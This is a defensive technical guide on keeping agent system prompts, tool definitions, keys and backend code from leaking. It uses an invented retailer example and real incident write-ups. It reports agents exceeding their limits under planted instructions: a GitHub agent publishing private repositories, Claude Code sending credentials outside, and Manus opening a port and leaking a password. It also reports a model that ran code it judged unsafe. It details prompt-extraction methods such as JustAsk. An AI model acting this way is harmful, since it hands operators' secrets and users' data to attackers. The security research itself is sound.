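# Protecting System Prompts, Tool Definitions and Backend Code in AI Agents Connected to Business Systems

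## How an agent is connected to business systems

An AI agent is software in which a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies connect agents to business systems such as order databases, payment services and customer records, so a shop's support agent can refund a broken item as well as explain the refund policy. Many agents can also run short programs that the model writes, which helps with arithmetic, spreadsheets and file conversion.

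An agent needs material that its operator may not want outsiders to see. The operator writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Each tool has a description of how the model should use it, and server code that carries out the work. That code needs keys, the passwords that programs use to open databases and payment accounts. Someone who gets to run a program in the right place may be able to read some or all of this material, depending on where the operator has put each item.

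### The components

A model cannot open a database by itself. In *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, Weber (2026) describes how the model produces only text, including the text of a tool call, while the surrounding system executes the call and holds the function code, service addresses and credentials.

Engineers call the program around the model the harness. This ordinary software assembles the model's prompt, passes on its tool calls and returns the results. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a report for the United Nations University, distinguishes the harness from the environment, which consists of the files, databases and services the agent acts on. The distinction matters for security because the harness controls which parts of the environment the model's text can affect.

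Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which services describe their tools to an agent and receive its calls. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server. Code that the model writes runs separately in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

### One refund, step by step

In this invented example, an online homeware retailer with 200,000 customers on file runs a support agent on its website. The agent has four tools: find order, read customer record, issue refund, and run Python code. Refunds up to $50 need no human approval. The retailer's own MCP server provides the first three tools. The harness itself provides the Python tool by passing programs to a sandbox.

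The system prompt is short:

```
You are the support assistant of an online homeware shop.
Help customers with orders, deliveries and refunds. Be brief and polite.
Find the order before you discuss it.
Before any refund, check the customer's record for earlier refunds.
You may refund up to $50 without approval.
Above $50, pass the case to a member of staff.
Use run_python for calculations.
```

Before any customer sends a message, the harness requests a list of tools from the MCP server, which returns a definition for each one. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows a server to vary the list according to the authorization sent with the request, so that a caller receives only the tools it has permission to use.

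A customer signs in and writes that a set of mugs arrived broken. The harness knows the customer number from the sign-in and puts it beside the message. It then sends the model the system prompt, the four tool definitions and the message together. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, explains that the company's service injects the definitions into the system message. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, that company's service builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions and the operator's own prompt. The model therefore receives the operator's instructions and the tool definitions together in a single text.

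The model responds with a call to the order tool, giving the tool's name and some arguments. The harness forwards the call to the MCP server. The server's code queries the order database, using a key that neither the model nor the harness needs access to, and returns the order. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again, because the model keeps no memory between requests. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) documents this cycle with a small agent whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Every request includes the system prompt and tool definitions. In the broken mugs example, the model makes four tool calls and then writes its answer, so the retailer's harness sends them five times.

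After the order, the model requests the customer's record and finds no earlier refunds. The mugs cost $40 and a lamp in the same order cost $60, but the customer paid $80 after a 20% voucher. The model writes a few lines of Python to calculate the refund as the mugs' share of the price paid, 40/100 × 80 = $32. The sandbox runs the program and returns the figure.

The sum needs only three numbers, but the sandbox may hold much more. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container, where code written by the model ran beside credentials.

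Finally the model calls the refund tool:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "customer_number": "C-104233",
    "order_number": "88120457",
    "amount_usd": 32.00,
    "reason": "damaged"
  }
}
```

The MCP server's code sends a refund request to the payment service, records the refund and returns a confirmation. The model then writes a reply to the customer. The table shows what each component holds before the chat and what each step adds.

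| Step | Model | Harness | MCP server | Sandbox | Business systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Nothing of the retailer's | System prompt, four tool definitions, keys for the model service and the MCP server | Three tool definitions, server code, keys for the databases and the payment service | Python and whatever else the operator put there | All orders, 200,000 customer records, the payment account |
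| Customer writes | System prompt, four definitions, customer number, message | + customer number, message | No change | No change | No change |
| Find order | + the order | + the order | The order, during the call | No change | No change |
| Read customer record | + one customer's record | + one customer's record | The record, during the call | No change | No change |
| Run Python | + program and result | + program and result | No change | + program, three prices, result | No change |
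| Issue refund | + confirmation | + confirmation | Refund details, during the call | No change | + a $32 refund |

The MCP server never needs the system prompt. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the host (the protocol's term for the application on the agent's side) and that each server receives only the context it needs. An attacker who broke into the retailer's MCP server would find keys and code, but not the agent's instructions unless someone had stored a copy there.

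The protocol also recommends having a person who can refuse a tool call. This suits an employee using an assistant, but in the retailer's chat window the user is a customer, who benefits from approving a refund. Approval therefore protects the retailer only if it comes from the retailer's staff.

### The tool definition and the code behind it

This is the definition of the refund tool as the MCP server sends it:

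```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "title": "Issue refund",
  "description": "Refunds all or part of an order to the original payment method. Use only after find_order has returned the order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "customer_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "C- followed by six digits"
      },
      "order_number": {
        "type": "string",
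        "description": "Eight digits, from find_order"
      },
      "amount_usd": {
        "type": "number",
        "description": "Amount to refund, in US dollars"
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "wrong_item", "other"]
      }
    },
    "required": ["customer_number", "order_number", "amount_usd", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
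  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool, and the model repeats it in every call. The `title` is an optional label that an application can show to people. The `description` covers what the tool does and when the model should use it.

The `inputSchema` sets out what a call must contain, in a standard notation called JSON Schema. Its `type` fixes the arguments as a set of named values, and `properties` lists those values. Each has its own type, here text (`string`) or a number, and usually a description. The `enum` under `reason` restricts that value to four choices. The `required` list names the values that every call must include, and setting `additionalProperties` to false rules out any value not listed under `properties`. OpenAI's interface calls the schema `parameters` and Anthropic's calls it `input_schema`, but the content is much the same. An MCP tool definition can also include icons,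 the form of the result and notes on the tool's behaviour.

Agents use tools more accurately when the tool definitions are detailed. Anthropic asks for a detailed description of what a tool does, when to use it and how it behaves, and OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly given only the text the model receives. However, an outsider can learn a lot from these definitions about how a company works. Even the short definition above discloses the format of the retailer's customer numbers. Six digits allow a million numbers and the retailer has 200,000 customers, so a random guess would match a real customer one time in five, and more often if the retailer numbers its customers consecutively.

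The schema controls only the format of a customer number, so a call containing a different customer's number is still well formed. The server must catch the mismatch, and the Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs and enforce access controls. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in values that the application already has. In its example, a refund function takes no parameters because the program supplies the order number. The retailer's harness already has the customer number from the sign-in, so the model does not need to supply it through a parameter in this definition.

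The backend logic is the server code and business rules that carry out a tool call. For the refund tool, this code finds the order, calculates how much the customer has already been refunded, calls the payment service with the retailer's key and records the refund in the accounts. The model must read the tool's definition to know that the tool exists and what to send, but it does not need to read the backend logic, because it receives the same result either way. An operator can therefore keep the server code entirely out of the model's prompt and the sandbox without affecting the agent's work.

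Programmers often write a tool's definition and its backend code together, so they can expose internal details to the model without noticing. *MCP Tools*, a study by Beretta, Carlock and Pease from the security company Elastic, describes how this happens in FastMCP, an open-source framework for building MCP servers. The programmer writes one function, and the framework takes the tool's name from the function's name, the schema from its parameters and the description from the comment at the top. The body of the function stays on the server. A remark in that comment about an internal system or an exception to the refund policy would therefore go to the model with the rest of the description.

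Business rules can be placed in the system prompt or in the server code. As first built, the retailer's agent has its $50 refund limit only in the system prompt. The model will usually respect the limit, but the prompt cannot prevent a $500 refund. Server code can block it by comparing the refund amount with the limit.

### Three levels of access

An attacker with conversation-only access can send text to the agent, directly or by planting it where the agent will read it, and can see or benefit from what the agent does next. Everything they attempt has to pass through the model. Their main technique is prompt injection, which uses text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. An attacker who succeeds can use the retailer's agent to issue refunds and open customer records, within whatever limits the server code enforces.

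Code access is the ability to run commands or programs of one's choice inside the agent's sandbox. The customer with the broken mugs lacked it because the model decided what the program would do, but a customer who gets the agent to run a pasted-in program has it. The model's discretion is then a much weaker safeguard, because an instruction to keep a file private may influence the model's reply but has no effect on a program that opens the file.

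Running code through an agent doesn't necessarily require breaking anything, because it is often an intended use of the product. Anthropic's documentation page *Code execution tool* describes a feature that lets the model run shell commands and edit files in a container. *We hacked Google's A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (2025), by security researchers at Lupin & Holmes, describes a button in Gemini for running code in its sandbox, which accepted users' own programs as well as the model's. Under the July 2024 rules of OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, running code inside the sandboxed Python interpreter was "an intended product feature" and earned no reward. The code had to run outside the sandbox to count as a finding.

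A sandbox can leak data without a sandbox escape, in which an attacker breaks through the isolation into the surrounding machine or network. If the retailer's sandbox contains a copy of the system prompt, a customer who can run code there can read it even though the isolation is working as designed. Cutting the sandbox off from the internet, as Anthropic does with its container, prevents data from leaving over the internet, but the program's output still goes back into the conversation, where the customer may be able to read it.

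Access beyond the sandbox means reaching the harness, the MCP server, the business systems or another customer's sandbox without going through the tools as the operator set them up. An attacker can get this access by escaping the sandbox or by using a key left inside it, which requires no flaw in the isolation, only a service that accepts the key. Anthropic says that in its early single-container design, a prompt injection only had to get the model to read its own environment. An attacker who obtained the tokens there could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. At the retailer, an attacker with a stolen key could go from the one record the agent had open to as many of the 200,000 records as the key could read.

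### Who might gain access

The most obvious attacker is a malicious user. Anyone with an account at the shop can open a chat and, because the agent can run Python, may be able to get code access with one request. They can also try as often as the retailer lets them.

An attacker can get text into the model's prompt without opening a chat, by putting it in a document that the agent reads. In the retailer's case, a marketplace seller could attach a note to an order. When a customer later asks about that order, the tool returns the note along with the delivery date, and the seller's text enters the prompt in the customer's session. Beretta and colleagues describe a demonstration of this kind of attack by the security company Invariant Labs. A developer had given an agent access to both public and private code repositories on GitHub. An attacker posted an issue, a kind of comment, in the public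 repository. When the developer asked the agent to check the open issues, it followed the attacker's text, collected files from the private repositories and published them in the public one. Beretta and colleagues attribute the leak to the agent's broad permissions and its handling of untrusted text, rather than to a vulnerability in GitHub's server or the model. OpenAI (2026) made attacks of this type eligible for a separate bounty if the attacker's text succeeds at least half the time.

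Compromised software packages give an attacker code access without any conversation with the agent. Sandboxes and MCP servers both rely on third-party code, and a malicious or hijacked package runs with the rights of the program that loads it. If that program is the MCP server, the attacker starts outside the sandbox, where the keys are kept. Beretta and colleagues note that many users install MCP servers straight from public repositories with little review, and they cite a March 2025 survey in which 43% of the implementations tested had flaws that let an attacker inject commands. Clients are also at risk from the servers they connect to. A flaw in mcp-remote, disclosed in 2025, allowed a malicious MCP server to run code on its clients' machines.

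An agent may also go outside its task with no attacker involved. The risks of harnesses that Liu identifies include agents that keep acting after their operator's intent has changed or after they have reached an explicit approval boundary.

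## Taking inventory of what the sandbox holds

In the table of the retailer's components, the sandbox held Python "and whatever else the operator put there". Anyone with code access can read most of that material, so the operator needs an inventory that lists everything a program in the sandbox can read or reach, where each item is, and who needs it there.

### How to run the inventory

The build recipe, a file of instructions for assembling the sandbox's disk, shows what the engineers meant to install. It doesn't show what installers, build tools or the hosting company added, or what arrives after the agent starts work. The operator should therefore inspect a running sandbox, then use the recipe to work out how each item got there.

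Engineers should launch the sandbox the way the live product does, fill it with invented customer data, and run their inspection program under the same account as the model's programs. An administrator account would reveal files that the model's programs cannot open. Engineers can also easily inspect the wrong machine. Willison (2024) quotes OpenAI's advice to bug hunters that ChatGPT's sandbox can be recognised by its unusually old kernel version and by a list of running programs in which "sandbox" is the only user. An operator can record similar signs for its own sandbox and check them before each inspection.

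The inspection program goes through every folder and records each file's path, size and owner, and whether the account can read or change it. It then lists the environment variables, running processes, open connections and mounted disks, and tries to connect to a prepared set of internal and external addresses. When it finds something that looks like a key, it should record the name and location but not the value, because its output may end up in the conversation and the logs.

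The agent can do much of the inventory itself. In *Peeking Inside Claude Code on the Web's Sandbox*, cw00h (2025) describes inspecting Anthropic's hosted coding agent one day after its release. Claude ran the inspection commands on request and summarised the results without a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). It also helped write a program that gave cw00h a direct command line in the sandbox. Attackers can expect the same cooperation. An operator who takes inventory this way should still read the raw output, because a model's summary can omit files or invent them.

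A sandbox whose contents change over time needs more than one inspection. Mistral's *Sandbox environment*, the documentation for its web coding agent, states that each session gets a separate sandbox, which is deleted when the session ends. Manus, a general-purpose agent that gives each task its own virtual computer, keeps files while the computer sleeps. It may recycle a sleeping computer after 7 days for free users and 21 days for Pro subscribers, but it copies uploads and finished work into the replacement. An operator with a design like Manus's should inspect a new sandbox, one in the middle of a task, and one that has just woken up.

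### Files, packages and compiled programs

Unwanted files often end up in the sandbox because someone copied a whole folder. A developer who needs one helper script there may copy the entire project, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and a hidden folder with the version history. That history can contain keys that someone deleted from the current files years ago.

Python packages usually install as readable source code. This is harmless for public packages, but it exposes the company's own code when the package is private. The installer's settings may also contain the address of an internal package store, sometimes with a password.

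Command-line programs for cloud services often save keys in the user's home folder, where other programs running under the same account can read them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request for the employee's saved cloud credentials. Claude read the credentials file and sent its contents to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The agent ran on an employee's computer, but a home folder copied into a hosted sandbox would contain the same file.

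Compiled programs need their own inspection because a list of file names doesn't show what is inside them. Compiling makes source code hard for people to read, but the program still contains a lot of ordinary text, such as error messages, internal addresses and descriptions of data. Some build tools also pack the original source files into the program. The inspection should extract this text and unpack any embedded files.

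### The Gemini sandbox

Google's Gemini had a program of this kind in its sandbox. In 2024 Google invited security researchers to Las Vegas to test its AI products, and gave some of them early access to a new version of Gemini. Lupin & Holmes published their account of the findings in March 2025.

The sandbox ran on gVisor, a Google system that stands between a program and the real operating system and handles the program's requests itself. Google offered up to $100,000 for an escape. A member of Google's security team suggested looking instead for data inside the sandbox that nobody was supposed to see.

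The sandbox had no command line and ran only a custom version of Python, but this version included Python's standard module for working with files. The researchers could therefore list the folders with each file's size and permissions, and they found a 579 MB program. All their attempts to connect to the outside failed, including web requests and name lookups. Printing the whole program at once made the sandbox hang, so they printed it in about 60 encoded pieces of about 10 MB each, collected the output from the web page and put the file back together.

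A tighter output limit of 10 KB per run would have slowed them down, because the same program would have needed more than 58,000 runs. But a key or a short system prompt fits into 10 KB, so an output limit gives little protection to small secrets.

The program contained folders of Python code from google3, Google's internal code repository. Google's security team had approved the code for exposure well before launch. However, the team left a marker for detecting attempts to copy the script in one file, which suggested that Google wanted to keep it secret.

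The code also showed how the sandbox called Google services such as Google Flights without a network connection. A program wrote a request to one local channel, a process outside the sandbox handled it, and the program read the answer from another channel. The 579 MB program contained the message format, so the researchers could write their own requests and call the tools directly.

When Gemini's agent launched the sandbox as part of a plan, the outside process listened for tool calls. When a user pressed the button to run code, the channels existed but the sandbox could not reach the tools. Working with Google's team, the researchers tried to influence the agent's planning step with injected text, and occasionally reached what appeared to be the more privileged sandbox, the one with tool access. An operator with more than one way of starting a sandbox therefore needs an inventory for each.

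The researchers had also noticed a type of request that looked as if it might read files on Google's internal systems. Google's team found that code in the sandbox could not use it. Google treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted, and the filters that check every tool call run outside it, so knowing the message format did not remove them.

The confidential material was in the same program, in files that define the structure of data passed between Google's systems. One file defined the categories Google uses to classify user data. At least 16 others came from its security systems and had names that referred to credentials, permissions and identity. The files contained no user data, but Google treats such definitions as highly confidential.

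An automated build step had added the definitions. The step adds security definitions to any program that seems to need them to enforce internal rules, but this program did not need them. Google's team had reviewed the sandbox's contents and approved them for disclosure, yet the definitions still shipped. Lupin & Holmes do not describe the repair. Given the cause, two possible repairs are switching the step off for programs that go into a sandbox and searching the finished program for internal definitions before release.

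Google's sandbox stayed isolated throughout, but the 579 MB still left it as ordinary program output. Because an isolated sandbox can still leak data, an operator has to check isolation and confidentiality separately.

### Environment variables, processes and logs

Environment variables are named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Developers use them for keys and internal addresses to keep these out of the source code. A program passes its variables to any program it starts, unless the developer prevents it. If a harness starts Python directly to run the model's code, that code may therefore receive the harness's keys.

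*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent platform that let users run Python and build their own tools. The testers asked the agent for code that would open a remote command line. The model recognised the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The tool builder ran users' code without involving the model. Inside the container, a lightweight form of sandbox, the testers found security certificates, internal system information and environment variables that pointed to internal services. They attributed this to the platform's failure to clean the container.

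The list of running processes often shows how the sandbox works. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's analysis for the security company Trend Micro, includes such a list from ChatGPT's data-analysis sandbox. One of the processes is a small web server, and Park worked out from its functions that it exchanges files, code and results with OpenAI's systems. In Anthropic's coding sandbox, cw00h found a supervisor program that apparently starts other programs and manages their memory. A hosted sandbox generally needs a program like these to receive work, so the operator can't remove it but can check which keys it uses.

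A key can be in a process's memory even if no file contains it. Depending on the system's settings, Linux may allow one program to read another's memory when both run under the same account, and an administrator account usually has wider access. Deleting an environment variable after startup does not reliably remove the key, because the program may have copied the value and other programs under that account may still be able to read the original variables. It is safest to assume that code in the sandbox can read any key that a process there uses.

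The inventory of keys can use a question from *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), a study of how agents handle credentials: where is the key physically when the agent makes a call that requires it? If a process outside the sandbox holds the key, the sandbox should contain no copy. Any copy found there is usually left over from testing or an older design.

Configuration files and logs accumulate more gradually. A local service may save its password in a settings file when it is installed, and a command line may keep a history of everything typed into it. Because models handle very long conversations poorly, some agent harnesses also save older parts to files that the model can search. In an October 2025 talk, recorded by yuntaozhang999 in *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Manus's chief scientist Yichao Ji said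 that Manus sometimes writes a whole conversation to a log file in the sandbox before summarising it. Operators who copy this design should check whether the saved text includes the system prompt, the tool definitions or customer records returned by tools.

### Mounted storage, local services and reachable addresses

Mounted storage is a folder or disk from elsewhere that appears inside the sandbox. It usually holds the user's uploads, a shared workspace or a store of files for the agent. The inventory should record where the storage really is, who else uses it, and whether the sandbox can change it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, mounts the user's chosen workspace folder and a settings folder. Each mount can be read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete. Anthropic also warns about symbolic links, which are files that redirect a program to another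 location. A link in a permitted folder can lead outside it, so the inspection should follow every link to its destination.

Write access matters even when the files are not secret. Park showed that a program planted in ChatGPT's sandbox could keep running in the background and replace links in documents the user uploaded later. It stopped only when the session ended, which could take hours. An inspection after a task should therefore look for processes the task left running.

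The inventory should also cover any browser in the sandbox. E2B, which supplies the sandboxes for Manus, mentions pausing a session while the agent waits for website credentials. Once someone has signed in, the browser normally stores a token that keeps them signed in, and a program that can read the browser's files may be able to use that token.

Local services are programs in the sandbox that accept requests from other programs there, such as code editors, databases and the web server that Park found. Many have weak passwords or none, because their developers expected only trusted programs to connect. The inspection should list every open port (a numbered entry point for connections) and any channels that are not ports. A search for ports alone would have missed the channel through which Gemini's sandbox called Google services.

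The inspection program finds reachable addresses by trying them, including the internal names it found in environment variables. It should also test name lookups and the cloud provider's metadata service, which can give credentials to programs that request them. In Anthropic's coding sandbox, cw00h could not open incoming connections and could send outgoing traffic only as web requests through a proxy that required authentication.

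A permitted address can let a program do more than the operator intended. Claude Cowork had to reach Anthropic's API, so its list of allowed addresses included it. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could supply the attacker's API key and get Claude to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. Anthropic now blocks requests that do not carry the session's own token. The address alone would have looked harmless, so the inventory should also list what a program can do at each address and with whose account.

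### Manus and its runtime code

In March 2025, days after Manus launched, a user asked the agent for the code that ran its sandbox and received it. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025), this revealed that Manus used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, 29 tools and an open-source program for controlling a browser. The prompts and tool definitions also became public in a collection posted by jlia0.

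Ji confirmed the basic design and played down the importance of the code. The sandbox code only received commands from the agents, and Manus had obfuscated it only lightly, making it somewhat harder to read. Users talked to a single "executor" agent, which had no access to the details of the planning and knowledge agents. Ji added that prompts extracted from the executor through jailbreaks were therefore usually invented.

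In *manus-open*, whit3rabbit soon republished the obfuscated runtime code in partly decoded form. The decoded version probably does not run, but someone studying the design can still learn from it. The obfuscation delayed readers a little but did not keep the code confidential.

Ji's description of the code's purpose is plausible, and a program that only receives commands can be sensible to leave in a sandbox. But the published prompt suggests that the runtime folder also held a library for calling paid data services at Manus's expense, because it includes an instruction to load the library from that folder. If the prompt is accurate, the folder gave outsiders a description of those services and a way to call them, though not necessarily the keys.

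Some of the collection may not be genuine, and one reader who asked jlia0 for a source got no answer in the thread. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* later examined the system prompt separately and found a tool that also appears in jlia0's list, which supports at least that part of the collection. The tool gives any port in the sandbox a public web address.

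Manus also ran a web version of the code editor VS Code in the sandbox. The heise online article *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search, Ubuntu sandbox* reports that Manus presented its coding results to users in this editor. The editor's password was in a local configuration file. An outsider could use the password only if the editor was reachable from outside the sandbox. The port tool, which was useful for showing customers a new website, could make it reachable, so an attacker who had the password could get in.

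Embrace The Red put instructions in a PDF and asked Manus to summarise it. The agent opened the editor's port to the internet, read the editor's password from the file where it was stored, and visited a web address that passed the password and the editor's new public address to the attacker. The attacker could then sign in and control the sandbox, including any documents and secrets in it. Manus never asked the user for approval.

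Embrace The Red reported this to Manus on June 1, 2025, but could not later determine which fixes the company had committed to. The recommended fixes were to restrict the addresses that Manus could contact, require approval before opening a port, and accept connections to an open port only from known addresses. Manus could also stop loading images from untrusted sites, since the attacker could send data out through image URLs. This case is a reason to list each local service in the inventory alongside the tools that can expose it.

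By October 2025 Manus had moved more of its tools into the sandbox. In the webinar that yuntaozhang999 transcribed, Ji said that long lists of tool definitions confused the model, so Manus gave it only 10 to 20 basic functions, such as reading files and running commands. The other tools became programs in the sandbox, including the one that connects to MCP servers. The model receives a short list of the most common programs and reads a program's built-in help when needed. This shortens the prompt but puts the tools' descriptions and at least some of their code where a user's program can read them.

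Ji also said that Manus had "a lot of API keys pre-installed" for services it paid for on users' behalf. This could mean that the keys were in the sandbox or on a server that the sandbox called. In January 2026, Manus published a more specific description of what its sandbox contains: the user's uploads, files the agent creates, and tokens that either the user supplies or Manus assigns to the user for calling services. Tying a token to one user limits the loss if that user reads it, and users can at least learn from the description that the token is there.

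The same page describes the sandbox as the user's own computer. Users have full administrator access by design, and Manus states that code in the sandbox cannot reach their account data or affect other tasks. A collaborator invited to a task can read the sandbox's files through the agent, so Manus disconnects linked services such as email and advises users to check for sensitive files before inviting anyone.

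It remains unclear whether Manus has changed the port tool. *Manus Agent Security Risks* (2026), a profile by the security company Adversa AI, still lists the tool as running without approval, but cites Embrace The Red's original post as evidence. The profile also cites later research in which the security company Aurascape used planted text to take over the sandbox and extract a user's email. Manus resumed independent operations in September 2026 after a failed acquisition by Meta, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). A business that uses Manus would need to run its own test of the port tool.

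Manus's design suits a personal computer in the cloud better than a shop, because most of the files in a Manus sandbox belong to the person using it. In the retailer's sandbox, a customer runs the code and almost everything else belongs to the retailer.

### The retailer's inventory

The retailer's engineers now inspect their own sandbox. They built it from a copy of the agent's project folder to save time. One engineer later added a database key while debugging, and another mounted a shared folder for a sales report that now runs elsewhere. The engineers also extract the text from a compiled helper program that formats order numbers, and find that it contains the layout of the whole order database.

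| Item | Location | Who needs it there | Can it be removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python and its standard library | System folders | The model's programs | No |
| Spreadsheet and chart packages | Package folder | Nobody; refunds need only arithmetic | Yes |
| System prompt | Copied project folder | Nobody; the harness has its own copy | Yes |
| Four tool definitions | Copied project folder | Nobody; the model receives them from the harness | Yes |
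| Server code for refunds | Copied project folder and its version history | Nobody; the MCP server runs its own copy | Yes, with the history |
| Layout of the order database | Compiled helper program | Nobody | Yes, with the program |
| Key that can read the order database | Environment variable | Nobody; left over from a repair | Yes; the retailer must also replace the key |
| Internal addresses of the MCP server and databases | Environment variables | Nobody | Yes |
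| Program that receives code and returns results | Program file and running process | The harness | No, but it needs no business keys |
| Session token | Memory of that program | The harness, to recognise the sandbox | No, but it can expire with the chat |
| Programs and results from earlier chats | Log folder | Nobody; engineers can read logs elsewhere | Yes |
| Last month's orders | Mounted shared folder | Nobody; the sales report runs elsewhere | Yes |
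| Current program and three prices | Temporary folder | The refund calculation | Yes, when the chat ends |
| Internal package store | Reachable address | Nobody; only the build uses it | Yes, by blocking the address |
| Cloud metadata service | Reachable address | Nobody | Yes, by blocking the address |

The agent uses only four of the 15 items while chatting with a customer: Python, the program that receives code, its session token and the current calculation. The engineers can remove or block the other 11 without changing what the agent does for customers.

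The engineers save the shortened list with the build recipe and set the build system to check every new version of the sandbox against it. If the build system finds an item that is not on the list, it stops the release until an engineer explains who needs that item.

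## What leaks through conversation alone

The retailer's engineers have removed the system prompt and tool definitions from the sandbox, so a customer's program can no longer read them there. But the harness still sends both to the model with every request, and the customer can ask the model about them. If the model recites its instructions in the chat, removing them from the sandbox has done very little to keep them confidential.

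### Why a model can disclose whatever it reads

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on everything in its context: the system prompt, the tool definitions, the customer's messages and the results of earlier tool calls. Labels show which parts come from the operator and which from the user. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes these labels as conventions, because the model's design does not separate the labeled parts. Developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's. This makes disclosure less likely, but a model cannot block access to text in its context the way file permissions stop unauthorized programs from opening a file.

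Many operators instruct the model not to disclose its system prompt. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines why such instructions fail. In three small open models, it measures attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when generating the next one. When an attack succeeded, the model gave most of its attention to the attacker's request and little to the protective instruction, starting with the first token of the answer.

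The request had only a small advantage in raw attention scores, but the model converts scores to weights exponentially, so a token whose score is higher by 2 gets about seven times the weight. Yang and colleagues call the result attention drift. They found that drift and leaks occur together, which doesn't prove that one causes the other. They then trained an addition to the prompt that pulled attention back to the protective instruction. This reduced the leaks, which supports their explanation.

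### Exact text and paraphrase

A leak can reproduce the prompt verbatim or paraphrase it. An attacker needs the exact text of a key, because a key with one wrong character doesn't work, but the retailer's $50 refund limit is just as useful to a customer in any wording.

Paraphrases of a system prompt can leak without an attack. *PromptKeeper* (2024) points out that ordinary questions about what an assistant can do reveal its role and restrictions, because the system prompt usually describes them.

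Researchers can check for a verbatim leak by searching the answer for the original text, but paraphrases are harder to score. In an example from *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the original instruction is to read a user's calendar. A version with the opposite meaning scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a faithful paraphrase scored 27.

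Many studies therefore compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists A and B point in the same direction:

sim(A, B) = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The score is 1 when the directions are identical. It can be high for a rewording, but also for two texts on the same subject that differ in an important detail. A similarity of 0.7 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of a prompt has leaked. *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test, in which a sentence counts as leaked only if it is similar to the original and the two imply each other.

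### From single requests to automated extraction

The first extraction attacks were simple. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) credits Perez and Ribeiro with showing in 2022 that a short request to print the preceding text could reveal a prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) reported recovering system messages from Claude and Bing Chat, and concluded that prompts are not secrets.

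Researchers then made the attacks more systematic. *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan et al., 2024) used a substitute model to optimise requests before sending them to real applications. Raccoon, a benchmark from the same year, contains hand-written requests in 14 categories. Both apply a prepared set of requests to every target.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, built an agent that adapts its requests to the target. Their system, JustAsk, has 28 questioning strategies, half of which use a single message and half a longer conversation. Some disguise the request as another task, such as translation or formatting, and others apply social pressure, such as a claim of authority. The list is fixed, and the agent learns only which strategies to use against a particular model. It gives each strategy a score:

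score = success rate + √2 × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of attempts so far, and n is the number that used this strategy. The second term is larger for strategies that the agent has rarely tried. After 10 attempts, a strategy that worked in two of its four attempts scores 0.5 + 1.07 = 1.57, while one that failed in its only attempt scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15. The agent tries the second one next, because a single failure is weak evidence that a strategy doesn't work.

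This rule matters mainly for resistant models. By the success measure in *Just Ask*, extraction succeeded on the first attempt for 85% of the models. In a test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, an agent that simply asked reached a similarity of 0.801 within three attempts, compared with 0.756 for JustAsk. With ten attempts, simply asking did no better, while JustAsk reached 0.889 and choosing among the strategies at random reached 0.867. Most of the gain at ten attempts came from using varied strategies, and the scoring rule added a little.

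### Claude Code and five other products

Zheng and colleagues first asked Claude Code, which was running on Claude Opus 4.5 at the time, for its system prompt, and it disclosed the text immediately. Its subagents, helper agents that handle parts of a task, refused at first but disclosed theirs after the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction strategies on them.

The introduction to *Just Ask* gives the length of Claude Code's instructions as 6,973 tokens, but the detailed results show that this is the total for five agents. The main agent's prompt has 1,707 tokens, and the four subagents' prompts have the other 5,266.

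Other people had already recovered these prompts by taking apart the software package that Anthropic distributes. The researchers compared their version of one subagent's prompt with that text and found a similarity of 0.94, which is good evidence that the model described its real instructions. But anyone who installed Claude Code already had the prompts on their computer, so the conversation disclosed nothing that Anthropic had kept from its users.

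JustAsk averaged a similarity of 0.703 across five more production assistants, with 15 attempts on each. Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent whose source code is public, scored 0.872. The other four, Codex CLI, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot CLI, scored between 0.621 and 0.680. Raccoon's prepared requests averaged 0.606 and PLeak's 0.503.

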